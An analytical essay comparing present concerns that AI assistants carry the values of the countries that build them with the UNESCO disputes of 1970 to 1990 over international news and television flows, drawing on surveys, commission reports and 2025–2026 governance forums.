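# The export of values through AI assistants, compared with past disputes over international media

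## Media flow disputes and the values of AI assistants

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that runs on a large language model and is used for answers, advice and writing. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Critics in many countries object that these products carry the values of the places where they are made. In the 1970s many governments, most of them in former colonies, made much the same complaint about foreign news, film and television.

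Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three commercial assistants a request that illustrates the critics' concern. The user, an eldest child, has been offered a career-changing job in another country and asks what to do. The parents are ageing and need regular support, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the extended family believes the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents insist that they will be fine, but the user can see them struggling.

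An assistant could reply that guilt is a poor guide, that the parents expect to manage, and that a paid carer and weekly calls would cover most of what they need. It could equally begin with who will take the parents to the doctor, then suggest that the employer might hold the job for a year or that the parents could move too. Many readers would find either reply sensible and kind. Neither reply states whether the user's plans outrank the parents' claims, but each implies an answer by what it treats as fixed. The first fits the care around the job, while the second does the opposite.

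An assistant's recommendation alone also does not show how it ranks values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people come to rely on AI advisers, includes a dilemma about a finance executive with two children who must choose between an art residency in another city and the current job. The study's materials argue for each option twice, once from self-direction and once from family security. The arguments for leaving are that the executive should follow a personal calling, or that work that keeps a parent healthy protects the household. The arguments for staying are that the executive should not let someone else's timetable set the pace, or that the family needs insurance and tuition fees. Similarly, an assistant could appeal to family duty in advising the eldest child to go abroad, because the salary would pay for better care.

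A model's value default is the position it takes on such a question when nobody has specified one. If a user adds "in my family the eldest stays, and I agree with that", the reply may well change. The dispute is mostly about what happens to users who don't state their views.

### The old complaint and the present one

After 1945 the United States backed the free flow of information, the doctrine that news and media should cross borders without state restriction. By the 1970s the receiving countries were objecting to flow imbalance, meaning that news and media moved mostly one way. Cong (2022) reconstructs their case in *Contesting Freedom of Information*. In 1974 UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, described "a handful of countries" as dominant "exporters of ideas and materials". Four Western news agencies (Reuters, Associated Press, United Press International and Agence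 France-Presse) controlled much of the news that passed between rich and poor countries, and even among poor countries. The receiving countries also objected to the content. Bogdan Osolnik, a Yugoslav journalist, wrote that the programmes on offer promoted consumption and "egoistic individualism", in conflict with the social realities of the receiving countries. The cultural imperialism thesis is scholars' name for the general claim that imported media replace local values with the exporter's. The campaign for a remedy was called the New World Information and Communication Order, or NWICO.

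The current complaint comes from a wider range of people and institutions than the earlier one. The United Nations panel, whose forty scientists serve in a personal capacity, wrote that AI systems "embed primarily English-speaking and global North cultural assumptions". UNESCO is involved again. ICCSD's *A New Expert Report from UNESCO Explores How AI is Transforming Culture* (2026) describes the September 2025 report of an expert group on AI and culture that UNESCO convened. George Mikros, a scholar at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, asks whose values a chatbot applies when it gives advice on marriage or forgiveness, and who decides when that advice conflicts with the views of parents, elders or clergy. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, argues that AI answers increasingly shape how people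 understand themselves and their history. The same article quotes Nick Couldry, a critic of the technology industry, who calls the taking of data for training "a deeply colonial act". Couldry's complaint is a separate one, because it would stand even if every answer were neutral, and payment and consent could settle it without changing the answers.

Governments of countries that export AI have also joined the dispute. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's president, Xi (2026), warned that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations". Xi leads one of the two countries whose firms build most of the leading models, so his warning is also partly a promotion of Chinese AI. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is more direct. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values"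 and observes that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan would also have federal contractors use only models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The White House presumably does not count American values as a bias, since people rarely notice a default that they share.

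Some reject the complaint, or at least distrust the people who make it. Cong records that governments and companies in poorer countries now use the charge of "digital colonialism" to justify keeping data at home. Liberal critics see this as censorship and protectionism, and some on the left see local elites using the language of liberation for their own ends.

### Four links

For the export of values to be real, four things have to hold together:

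1. A few countries supply most of what the others use.
2. The product carries values.
3. Using it changes what people value or how they act.
4. The users have no adequate local alternative.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, so each needs its own evidence. Much of the public argument makes the mistake of moving straight from the number of American models to the erosion of other cultures, as if the steps between were obvious.

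Concentrated supply matters for the export of values only if the product conveys values. The United Nations panel lists several points in the AI supply chain where a single company holds 80% or more of the world market, including the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print advanced chips. No company has that large a share of the chatbot market. ASML's dominance may be a serious problem, but its machines do not convey views on matters such as the care of the elderly. Where products do convey values, the effect also depends on how the suppliers differ. If American and Chinese assistants gave an eldest child different advice about caring for elderly parents, a third country would be importing a choice between two foreign outlooks, which is a different problem from importing one.

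An assistant might also carry few values of its own. It could set out the considerations and let the user rank them, though their order and wording would still slightly favor some over others. Or its default could match what most people in the receiving country already think, in which case it would introduce no foreign values, wherever the company is based.

An effect on users is the hardest link to establish. The eldest child may read a reply that favours the job abroad, find it cold, and stay. Or the child may have decided weeks ago and be looking for support. To show an effect, a researcher has to compare people who used the assistant with similar people who did not, and check whether any difference lasts. An assistant may have more influence than film or television had, because it responds to a user's own decision as the user makes it, but it may have less, because the user can argue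 back and most requests have nothing to do with filial duty. The United Nations panel's position on effects is much weaker than its statement about embedded assumptions might suggest. It describes the evidence on AI's cultural impact as "still emerging" and the route from individual conversations to effects on a whole society as poorly understood.

Whether an alternative is adequate depends on the use. An aunt or a priest may give better advice about parents than any software, but they will not be better at writing a report or a program, and people who open an assistant for work tend to have it open when a personal question comes up. This is one argument for a national model, a language model that a country builds or adapts to serve its own people, usually with public money. National models are part of a broader effort, sovereign AI, in which states try to own or control models, data or computing.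 A country can also change suppliers. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models as an attractive option for governments that want more control than a contract with an American provider allows. But a Chinese model is no more local in Nairobi than an American one, and local engineers who adapt it start from what its makers put in.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argues in AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026) that countries should choose AI by what it can do, not by where it comes from. Her argument is persuasive for translation or coding, where buyers can check the result. It is less clear how a buyer would check advice to an eldest child, because people disagree about what good advice would be. Even if all four links held, some users would welcome the outcome, because the eldest child may want the answer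 that the extended family dreads.

### How developers make an assistant, and what researchers compare it with

Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of books, websites, forums and news. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given the eldest child's message, it might produce a reply or just continue the message. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example requests with suitable answers until it responds like an assistant. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, the developer writes instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation and that users normally do not see. These change how the model responds without changing the model itself.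 Values can enter at any stage, through the advice columns in the corpus, the people who wrote the example answers, the tastes of those who compared two replies about ageing parents, or an instruction to support the user's own choices. An outsider who sees only the finished reply cannot tell which of these was responsible.

To call a default foreign, a researcher also needs to know what people in the receiving country think. The usual measure is the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. Interviewers ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions about family, religion, divorce, authority, the roles of men and women, and politics. In the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, they asked how far respondents agreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, a question very close to the eldest child's problem.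 A researcher can place an assistant's replies and a country's average survey answer on the same scale from collectivist to individualist, then subtract one from the other.

The subtraction looks more exact than it is. Respondents give an opinion about what children in general owe their parents, which is different from advising a struggling niece. A national average can also fall at a midpoint that few people hold, if half the country agrees strongly and the other half disagrees. Jeripity Venkata pairs the eldest child's request with a survey item that the paper labels "obedience", but the item on long-term care seems a closer match and might produce a different gap between assistant and country. The survey is still the best common measure available, mainly because people in so many places answer the same questions.

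### Values, knowledge, language and censorship

A foreign assistant can serve a country badly in ways that have little to do with values, and the debate mixes these up constantly.

One problem is that AI models can lack cultural knowledge. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University told Axios that models often describe all Indian food as rich, aromatic and spicy, although regional cuisines differ a great deal. Lakshmi (2025) cites tests in which models prompted in other languages still used references from English-speaking cultures, such as Thanksgiving. Better data can correct these errors of fact or fit, and people who disagree about filial duty can still agree on what cooks in Kerala put in a curry. But better knowledge does not settle which values a model should apply. A model could accurately describe the duties of an eldest son in India and still advise him to take a job that conflicts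 with them.

AI assistants also work better in some languages than in others. UN Geneva (2025) recalls that in ChatGPT's early days a question in English brought a detailed reply, while the same question in French brought two paragraphs and an apology. Weak language ability can also cause more serious errors. The United Nations panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Yet a model that wrote flawless Tigrinya could still default to the same values as it does in English. To separate language ability from default values, Jeripity Venkata sent requests in both English and the local language, with and without a sentence naming the user's country.

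The panel itself is not careful about this. Its statement is about cultural assumptions, but most of the supporting points on culture concern how many languages the models handle. The campaigners of the 1970s also mixed different complaints. Osolnik objected to the values in imported programmes, whereas Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister, told a meeting of information ministers in 1976: "We want to hear Africans on events in Africa." Gandhi's complaint was about who describes a place and whether they get it right, and a more accurate foreign press would have partly met it.

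Political censorship differs from all of these because it is deliberate. A state requires or forbids certain answers, and the developer complies. According to CSET, the American action plan directs a federal standards agency to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives. A model could badly fail this test for political control and still give the eldest child advice that a family in Ohio would find unremarkable, while another could pass and encourage individualism in every user. The United Nations panel suggests that state control of the media might also shape a model's answers through its training data. If so, the distinction is less clear, because a developer abroad could pass on a government's line without being ordered to.

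## The UNESCO dispute over news and information, 1970 to 1990

The governments that built the United Nations system after 1945 wrote the free flow of information into its founding texts. UNESCO's constitution commits the organisation to promote "the free flow of ideas by word and image". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". The principle had appeal after a war in which governments had used press and radio as weapons, and it also suited American business. Herbert Schiller, an American critic of the media industry, studied post-war statements by US media managers and argued that they had redefined a human right as the worldwide extension of their companies' property rights. Cong, who summarises this work, adds that the Dutch scholar Cees Hamelink found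 supporting evidence in the dealings between banks and media companies. Schiller may well be right about motives, but they do not settle whether the doctrine was fair, because a company can profit from a good rule.

The challenge came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly former colonies that had joined neither bloc in the Cold War. Its members' complaints went beyond the four big news agencies. In the 1970s it cost much less to send a message from New Delhi to London than to Kabul, which is far nearer, because the old imperial capitals still controlled the channels. Western editors treated news as whatever was out of the ordinary, so they reported a flood or a coup in a poor country but not a slow rise in literacy. A UNESCO commission later added that rich countries received the best of poor countries' music and dance and sent back much of the worst of their own output. The price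 of a message is better evidence than this last complaint, which is largely a matter of taste, because anyone could check the price.

UNESCO took up the cause at its General Conference of 1974 and described the power of Western mass media as "cultural intrusion" and "cultural alienation". Two years later, in Nairobi, member states passed resolutions that led the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, to set up a commission on communication problems. Seán MacBride, an Irish winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, chaired it. Its sixteen members included Bogdan Osolnik and the novelist Gabriel García Márquez, along with an American and a Russian.

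UNESCO's remedy was a "free and balanced flow" of information, but nobody could say exactly what would count as balanced. It might have meant equal hours of television between India and the United States, or news in proportion to population, and neither is very sensible. Osolnik offered conditions instead of a measure: countries should respect the equality of all nations and cultures, accept that values differ, and hold communicators responsible for upholding the principles of the United Nations. Any country should also have the right to protect its sovereignty through its policy on culture and information. Few people would object to respecting other cultures, but this right gives a government power over what its citizens see.

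### Satellite television

Direct satellite broadcasting made the question urgent because it could remove governments' last point of control. A foreign film needed a local cinema or station, and a government could refuse permission to show it. A satellite could send pictures straight to a household's receiver, and viewers did not need to be able to read.

The Soviet foreign minister asked the United Nations in August 1972 to take up the matter of satellite television broadcasts, as the report *Preparation of an International Convention on Principles Governing the Use by States* (1972) records. Many countries outside the Soviet bloc also feared foreign influence through such broadcasts, though opponents later portrayed the whole campaign as a Soviet project. Chile's delegate warned that year of political and cultural "contagion" from large foreign monopolies, but in the same speech called satellite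 television potentially one of the greatest benefits to mankind. In November the UN General Assembly voted 102 to 1, with seven abstentions, to work out principles for the broadcasts; the United States cast the vote against. UNESCO's declaration of 15 November 1972 went further, requiring broadcasting countries to obtain the "prior agreement" of receiving countries.

The negotiations took ten years. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. A German legal study, *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984), reports that Western states voted against it. Support had hardly changed since 1972, but the opposition had grown from one country to thirteen, probably because it is easier to vote for drafting principles than for the finished text. Under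 that text, a state that plans a service has to notify the receiving countries and consult any that ask. Cong reads this as a retreat from prior agreement. The retreat was only partial, since the General Assembly also wanted each service to rest on agreements or arrangements between states, but the principles were not binding and a broadcaster's government could disregard them.

A parallel dispute concerned satellites that photograph crops and minerals. Argentina and Brazil argued that a country's sovereignty over its natural resources should extend to information about them. They lost, and principles adopted in 1986 gave the photographed country access to the data and a right to consultation, but no power to forbid the photographs. This was an early dispute over who may take a country's data, and it had little to do with values.

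### The 1978 Declaration and Resolution 4/19

The developing countries also wanted rules for the press. Under one proposal, states would be internationally responsible for what their media did abroad. Syria wanted states to do their utmost to steer even media outside their direct jurisdiction towards peace and international understanding. Another proposal would have given governments a right of correction when a false report damaged national prestige or relations between states. Some Third World and socialist governments held that freedom of information covered only truthful and objective information. Many Western governments objected to all of this. After eight years of argument, UNESCO adopted the Mass Media Declaration in 1978 without state responsibility or the right of correction. The developing countries instead received a promise of technical and economic aid for their media.

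The MacBride commission's report, *Many Voices, One World*, followed in 1980 and was also a compromise. It called communication "a basic individual right, as well as a collective one", whereas the Non-Aligned countries had put collective needs first. The commission also opposed licensing journalists. Sergei Losev, its Soviet member, complained that "the position of developing countries has been eroded".

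UNESCO's General Conference responded with Resolution 4/19, a list of eleven considerations on which a new order could rest. Each side got some of what it wanted. For critics of the market, the resolution called for eliminating imbalances and the harmful effects of monopolies, "public or private". It also included freedom of the press and freedom for journalists, which press organisations wanted, though it called the journalists' freedom "inseparable from responsibility". Its call to remove "internal and external obstacles" to a free flow applied both to governments that blocked news at home and to foreign companies that dominated the market. It asked developing countries to improve their own equipment and training, and developed countries to show a "sincere will" to help.

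The list included respect for each people's cultural identity but gave no rule for weighing that identity against press freedom when the two conflict. Most of the dispute was about that conflict. Some critics pointed out that a reader could interpret the whole resolution in a Western way that left the liberal idea of free information unchanged.

### Ownership and censorship

Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's secretary of state for information and a member of the commission, made the movement's best argument. He argued that a right to send information across borders is of little use to someone without a news agency, a transmitter or a satellite channel. If a few companies own those things, a rule that only forbids government interference protects the companies and leaves everyone else as "mere consumers of information sold as a commodity". Masmoudi asked only that countries apply freedom of information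 "fairly and equitably for all nations", not that they abolish it.

This diagnosis holds up well. An Indian editor who wanted to exchange news with Kabul faced a high price even where no law prevented it. The MacBride commission also found that the defenders of free flow applied it selectively. Rich countries exported films and news freely but restricted access to scientific knowledge and industrial research through intellectual property law and export controls. Western governments answered that strong intellectual property rights encourage firms to share technology. They may have been right, but they were then accepting that a good flow can need rules, which they tended to deny for television.

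Masmoudi's argument is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Restricting Reuters would not have given Tunis a better news agency, and might have left Tunisian readers with less news. The argument supports building up the weaker side with money, training or cheaper lines, and perhaps breaking up monopolies. It supports holding back the stronger side only if foreign material crowds out local material, and facts about ownership cannot show whether that happens. Masmoudi also wanted to treat the right to information as a right of whole communities. In practice the government would have exercised such a right, though Cong observes that the movement hardly discussed who would do so.

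Western governments and press bodies objected that someone would have to do the balancing, and that a state would use it to justify censorship. The early proposals gave them good grounds for this objection. A government that is liable for its newspapers' conduct abroad has a strong reason to supervise them, and one that can demand corrections in the name of national prestige will be tempted to call embarrassing reports false.

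The record of some leading advocates weakened their case. When Indira Gandhi asked in 1976 for Indian explanations of Indian events, India was under emergency rule and her government was censoring the country's newspapers. Vidya Charan Shukla, the minister in charge of that censorship, dismissed the "free" flow of information as nineteenth-century liberalism. The Non-Aligned countries' news pool, founded in 1975, redistributed items through the national news agencies of Yugoslavia, Tunisia and Iraq, and none of these three countries had a free press at the time.

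The movement's advocates replied that governments can censor whether or not they have a formal communication policy, and whether the media are public or private. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because an international text in favour of state control would have made censorship easier to defend. They had a stronger case in Chile, which showed that a press free from its own government can still serve the purposes of a foreign one. The mainstream press there had constitutional freedom and the support of US agencies, including the CIA, while it attacked the policies of Salvador Allende, the elected president whom the army overthrew in 1973.

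The proposals of the mid-1970s justified the charge of censorship, but the texts UNESCO adopted gave it much less support. By 1980, UNESCO had dropped the provisions on state responsibility and the right of correction and had included press freedom.

### Splits inside the movement

The compromises also exposed disagreements among the advocates. The Non-Aligned countries had spoken of a "new international" information order, and at UNESCO this became a "new world" order. Kaarle Nordenstreng, a Finnish scholar who was among the first to measure the imbalance, thought the change was meant to weaken the campaign. The word "international" tied it to the New International Economic Order, the developing countries' campaign in the same years to change the terms of the world economy. To him, "world order" suggested a theory of interdependence, in which poor countries would cooperate with the existing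 system instead of changing it. UNESCO then added qualifiers. The order became "more just and more balanced", and some academic critics disliked even the word "more", because it implied adjustment rather than a break. Later it became "an evolving and continuous process", which set no deadline.

The advocates disagreed more deeply about what information is. Masmoudi considered it a social good, not merchandise, and thought all countries should have equal access to it. Jan Pronk, the commission's Dutch member, called it "a scarce economic good or service" but did not trust the market with it. Producers can influence the demand for information and still have it after they sell it, and Pronk considered the international trade in it about as free and competitive as the trade in crude oil. Hamelink saw information as a national resource and included computer data as well as news and culture. He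 thought poor countries might find it easier to exploit than a resource like copper, because they could sell the same data many times.

Cong finds an underlying consensus in these views that information is a public good. If so, the consensus was weak, because a state that owns its information as it owns its copper can withhold it or sell it to the highest bidder, and either would prevent the equal access Masmoudi called for.

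Most advocates were optimistic about technology. Boobli George Verghese, the commission's Indian member, saw "no cause to fear technology" as long as countries bought it carefully. Officials without technical knowledge had paid high prices for equipment that did not suit local conditions, and he recommended "simple, rugged, low cost" alternatives. García Márquez and Juan Somavía, the commission's Chilean member, objected that the promise of technology was "neither neutral nor value-free". Schiller similarly argued that technologies from advanced capitalism were embedded in its structure and served those who held power in it.

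The disagreement over whether broadcasting equipment is neutral had practical consequences. Most of the movement thought it was, which made the problem a shortage of transmitters that rich countries could solve with money. This left its members in a weak position to refuse when the West offered equipment. On the other view, the equipment brings with it a particular way of organising the media, so aid may worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

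### Aid, withdrawals and Windhoek

The offer became the International Programme for the Development of Communication, which UNESCO created in 1980 to finance media projects in developing countries. Western governments did not object to technical help, and UNESCO's later resolutions concentrated on it. American media organisations were less satisfied, and some accused UNESCO of having "declared war against the Western free press" and saw the information and economic campaigns as a plan for a global socialist state. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed in 1985.

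The United States also had other reasons for leaving. UNESCO's quarrels over Israel had angered Washington for years, and Ronald Reagan's administration was much more hostile to the organisation than Jimmy Carter's had been. Still, the timing casts doubt on the idea that milder wording would have kept the Americans in, because they left six years after UNESCO had dropped the most contentious clauses and four years after it had turned to aid.

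In 1989 UNESCO adopted a new communication strategy, which accepted a better balanced flow of information as an aim but only "without any obstacle to freedom of expression". Two years later African newspaper journalists met at a UNESCO seminar in Windhoek, in newly independent Namibia, and issued a declaration in favour of an independent and pluralistic press. They wanted newspapers to be free from government and economic control, and they defined pluralism as "the end of monopolies of any kind". They kept the old complaint about concentrated ownership but directed it at governments at home as much as at companies abroad. The Windhoek Declaration matters as evidence because these journalists were among the people whom the new order was meant to help.

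In 1992, UNESCO's aid programme began letting private media apply for money on the same terms as public bodies, with editorial independence as a criterion. The member states endorsed the declaration in 1995. Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

### The forums of 2025 and 2026

The United States announced on 22 July 2025 that it would withdraw from UNESCO. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) describes this as the country's third withdrawal. The United States remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

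The official reasons for withdrawing differ from those of the 1980s. The U.S. State Department's *The United States Withdraws from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural* (2025) cites UNESCO's admission of Palestine, its "divisive social and cultural causes" and its focus on the UN's development goals, which the department calls a "globalist, ideological agenda". It does not cite press freedom. Cottiero and Haggard note in *Here We Go Again* (2025) that both Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed Palestine's membership since 2011.

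The withdrawal will have little direct effect on UNESCO's main legal work on AI and culture, because the United States never joined the treaty concerned. The 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions affirms the right of states to support their own cultural industries. In June 2025 its parties agreed to study a binding protocol for the digital environment and to update their guidelines for generative AI, according to CDCE (2025), a Canadian coalition of cultural organisations. In February 2026 the convention's committee recommended a protocol, with what CDCE (2026) called near-unanimous support. The parties still have to adopt it, and their next conference is in 2027. IFCCD (2026), the international federation of such coalitions, reports that the committee gave itself more time for the guidelines. Both groups campaign for the protocol, so their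 accounts are probably optimistic.

They mainly want protection for artists. IFCCD insists on authorisation, payment and transparency, and it opposed wording that would recognise a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom. The announcement of UNESCO's 2026 report on the convention, *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, had a similar emphasis. It led with a projection that creators could lose up to 24% of their revenue by 2028. A protocol could deal with all of this without changing an assistant's advice to the eldest child.

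Governments take up the broader argument in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), and the next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinated the secretariat. The case for holding the Dialogue resembles arguments made in the 1970s. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) explains that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the rules and that the Dialogue "corrects that imbalance". In the written consultations beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups began with safety.

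The Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc, spoke together with China and asked for technology transfer, financing, infrastructure and full respect for national sovereignty. Masmoudi would have recognised most of these demands and might have found them timid. The financing is to be voluntary, and the Group did not ask for prior consent before a foreign company offers an assistant to a country's citizens, or for a right to correct what the assistant tells them about their government. It also did not propose that states should answer for their AI companies' conduct abroad, or mention culture.

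According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Gabon's minister for the digital economy told a session on the social and cultural implications of AI that the technology was "largely shaped by Western culture and values". The minister concluded that local adaptation is a big opportunity, not that anyone should keep the technology out. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, feared that young people would switch to English, and also said that Estonia was too small to build its own AI platform for schools and had worked with OpenAI and Google on one. Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, which works with 42 African countries, came closest to Masmoudi's position, arguing that access to AI does not by itself create prosperity and that countries need the capacity to shape it. A director at AI Singapore, a national research programme, advised countries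 with small budgets to use what is already free rather than compete on computing power. Verghese had given much the same advice about broadcasting equipment.

As in 1980, governments found it easier to agree about equipment than about values, and little of the cultural argument reached the official conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of agreement. One is devoted to the shortage of infrastructure, computing power and skills, while culture appears only once, in a list of AI's "implications".

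The United States still opposes international rules, but fewer countries now side with it. In 1982, twelve other countries joined it in voting against the rules on satellites. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that only the United States pushed back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), by contrast, welcomed the Geneva meeting as "a unique moment".

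In the 1970s, receiving countries invoked sovereignty against American media, but in New Delhi the American delegation urged other countries to pursue sovereign AI and to build it on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In Geneva, Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for something like free flow, an open global market in which every model, open or closed, could compete for users everywhere. Chinese developers, whose open models have spread quickly, would benefit from such a market, much as American news agencies benefited from the doctrine of 1945.

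## Who supplies and who receives television, news and AI assistants

When governments first complained about foreign television, nobody had worldwide figures for it. Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis supplied the first ones in UNESCO's *Television Traffic* (1974), a survey they ran from the University of Tampere in Finland. They gathered questionnaires from more than fifty countries on what kinds of programmes were broadcast and how much came from abroad. UNESCO's *International Flow of Information*, Hamid Mowlana's 1985 review of such research, gives their estimates that the United States sold about 150,000 hours of programmes abroad a year, Britain and France about 20,000 each, and West Germany 6,000. Programmes moved one way, from a few big exporters to everyone else, and most were entertainment.

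Some hours of exported television cost far more than others, so a region's share of sales by volume can differ widely from its share by income. According to a passage from the survey reprinted in the film magazine Cinema Canada, Latin America took about a third of the major American exporters' foreign sales by volume, and the Far East and East Asia took another third. By income, the largest customers were Canada (19%), Australia (18%), Japan (17%) and Britain (12%), which together paid two thirds of the total. Latin American stations therefore paid very little for the large amount of American television they bought.

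That low price explains much of the flow without assuming any plan to spread American values. Chen (1987), in *The Flow of Television Programs From United States To Latin America*, quotes the geographer Peter Gould's description of a programme planner in a poor country, who worries first about filling a hole in the schedule two weeks from now and much less about cultural imperialism. Chen calls the description "a little exaggerated; but true!"

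### The survey ten years later

Varis repeated the survey in 1983, again in more than fifty countries, and published the results as UNESCO's *International Flow of Television Programmes* (1985). In an interview with the Latin American journal Chasqui (1984), he reported that imports filled about a third of airtime on average and that little had changed since 1973. The share varied a lot by region, as these figures from the interview show.

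| Region or country, 1983 | Imported share of airtime | Main sources of the imports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | under 1% | mostly Britain |
| Western Europe | about 30% | United States 44%, Britain 16% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 35.5% | mostly the United States and Britain |
| Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda | almost 40% | in Kenya, over half from the United States |
| Arab countries | 42% | other Arab countries about a third, United States 32% |
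| Latin America | about half | United States about three quarters |

Regional averages hide large differences between broadcasters. In Asia and the Pacific, New Zealand's second channel imported 75.1% of its programmes, while the Calcutta station of India's state broadcaster imported 2.9%. New Zealand was much richer than India, so a shared language and a small audience probably mattered more than poverty.

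The world average is also a poor guide to what people watched, because it describes schedules and does not weight countries by their number of viewers. Almost half of the world's television audience lived in the United States, which imported almost nothing, and the Soviet Union, which imported only 18% of its entertainment. If Varis had weighted countries by their viewers, the foreign share would probably have been well below a third, though this would not change what was broadcast to a viewer in Lima.

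The hour of broadcast also matters. In Latin America, except for Brazil and Cuba, foreign programmes filled a larger share of peak hours than of the whole day. A 1977 study of seven European channels, reviewed by Mowlana, also found imports concentrated at peak times on Mondays and weekends. But a peak-time slot does not guarantee viewers. Joseph Straubhaar, an American scholar of Brazilian television, found that the number of imported programmes in Brazil rose between 1963 and 1977 while their share of the audience fell.

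Varis did find one change, an increase in trade within regions. About a third of the Arab countries' imports now came from other Arab countries, and about a tenth of Latin America's came from within Latin America. Chen compared two weeks of schedules from 1973 and 1983 across sixteen Latin American countries and found that large ones such as Brazil and Argentina had cut their imports by more than small ones such as Paraguay and El Salvador. A big country can spread the cost of a drama series over many viewers. A small country that stops buying from Hollywood may buy from Brazil instead, which some scholars at the time called sub-imperialism.

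### The news agencies

The four Western news agencies looked even more dominant than the American television exporters. Mowlana puts their combined output at 32.85 million words a day, about thirty times the 1.09 million for five smaller competitors: the German, Italian, Spanish and Yugoslav agencies and Inter Press Service, which specialised in the Third World.

The ratio exaggerates their power abroad. Associated Press alone accounted for 17 million of the words, and it earned 80% of its revenue in the United States, its vice president, Stanley Swinton, said in 1978 in *The Third World and the Press*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. Much of what the agency wrote was presumably for American editors and of little interest elsewhere. Reuters put out less than a tenth as many words, but that doesn't mean it was only a tenth as important to the rest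 of the world.

A better measure is the share of a newspaper's foreign news that came from the four agencies. Fernando Reyes Matta, a Chilean researcher, examined sixteen dailies in fourteen Latin American countries and put the share at 80%. In fourteen Asian newspapers in 1977, the big Western agencies supplied more than three quarters of the news about other Third World countries. The flow of news was also unbalanced in most of Eastern Europe, where the Soviet agency TASS was the main supplier.

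These figures still don't account for editors' choices. Wilbur Schramm and Erwin Atwood followed stories from the agencies' wires into nineteen Asian dailies and found that what the dailies printed depended a good deal on each country's own national agency. In the United States, Cleveland Wilhoit and David Weaver compared two wire services with eleven small newspapers in Indiana. The wires carried a fairly rich mixture of stories, including some about development, but the newspapers printed mostly those about violence. Editors were therefore partly responsible for the image that Indiana readers received of countries such as India.

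Even the Third World's share of the news was in dispute. On the same 1978 programme, Narinder Aggarwala, an Indian journalist, complained that the Third World had three quarters of the world's people but only a quarter of the news from the wire services. Swinton answered that the share was slightly over half. Both figures had a basis. Stories about the Third World alone made up 26.5% of the total, and Swinton had added those that also involved a rich country. A report on an American company's copper mine in Zambia would count only towards Swinton's figure. It isn't obvious who was right, since such a story might be about Zambia or only set there.

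Telegraph rates and satellite charges helped to keep the pattern in place. Telegraphing London from New Delhi was cheaper than telegraphing Kabul. By Mowlana's figures, the first ten minutes of television pictures by satellite cost $600 in New Zealand and $2,000 in Pakistan in August 1980, and between $640 and $1,000 in most other countries in the region. Such charges make it expensive for a poor country's broadcaster to exchange pictures with its neighbours, even if its editors want to.

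At the turn of the twentieth century, Americans themselves complained that Reuters controlled the news of their country abroad, according to an essay in Nieman Reports' *Commemorative Double Issue*. Kent Cooper, who later ran Associated Press, wrote a book about it, complaining that "Reuters decided what news was to be sent from America". The United States escaped this control by building its own agency, which a huge home market paid for. Few of the countries that complained in the 1970s had such a market.

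### Counting AI assistants

Nobody can repeat the television survey for AI assistants, because an assistant has no schedule. Varis could mark each programme in a fortnight of television as domestic or foreign, but the equivalent for an assistant would be millions of private conversations stored on a company's servers. The United Nations panel's figures show that the flow is large and starts mostly in the United States and China. To find out who receives what, researchers have to rely on substitute measures, each of which is inaccurate in a different way.

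The number of people in a country who use AI assistants is the closest equivalent to a count of television sets. A student who asks for one translation a week counts the same as someone who discusses their marriage with an assistant every night. The count also tends to miss people who unknowingly use a model that a bank or phone company has built into its service.

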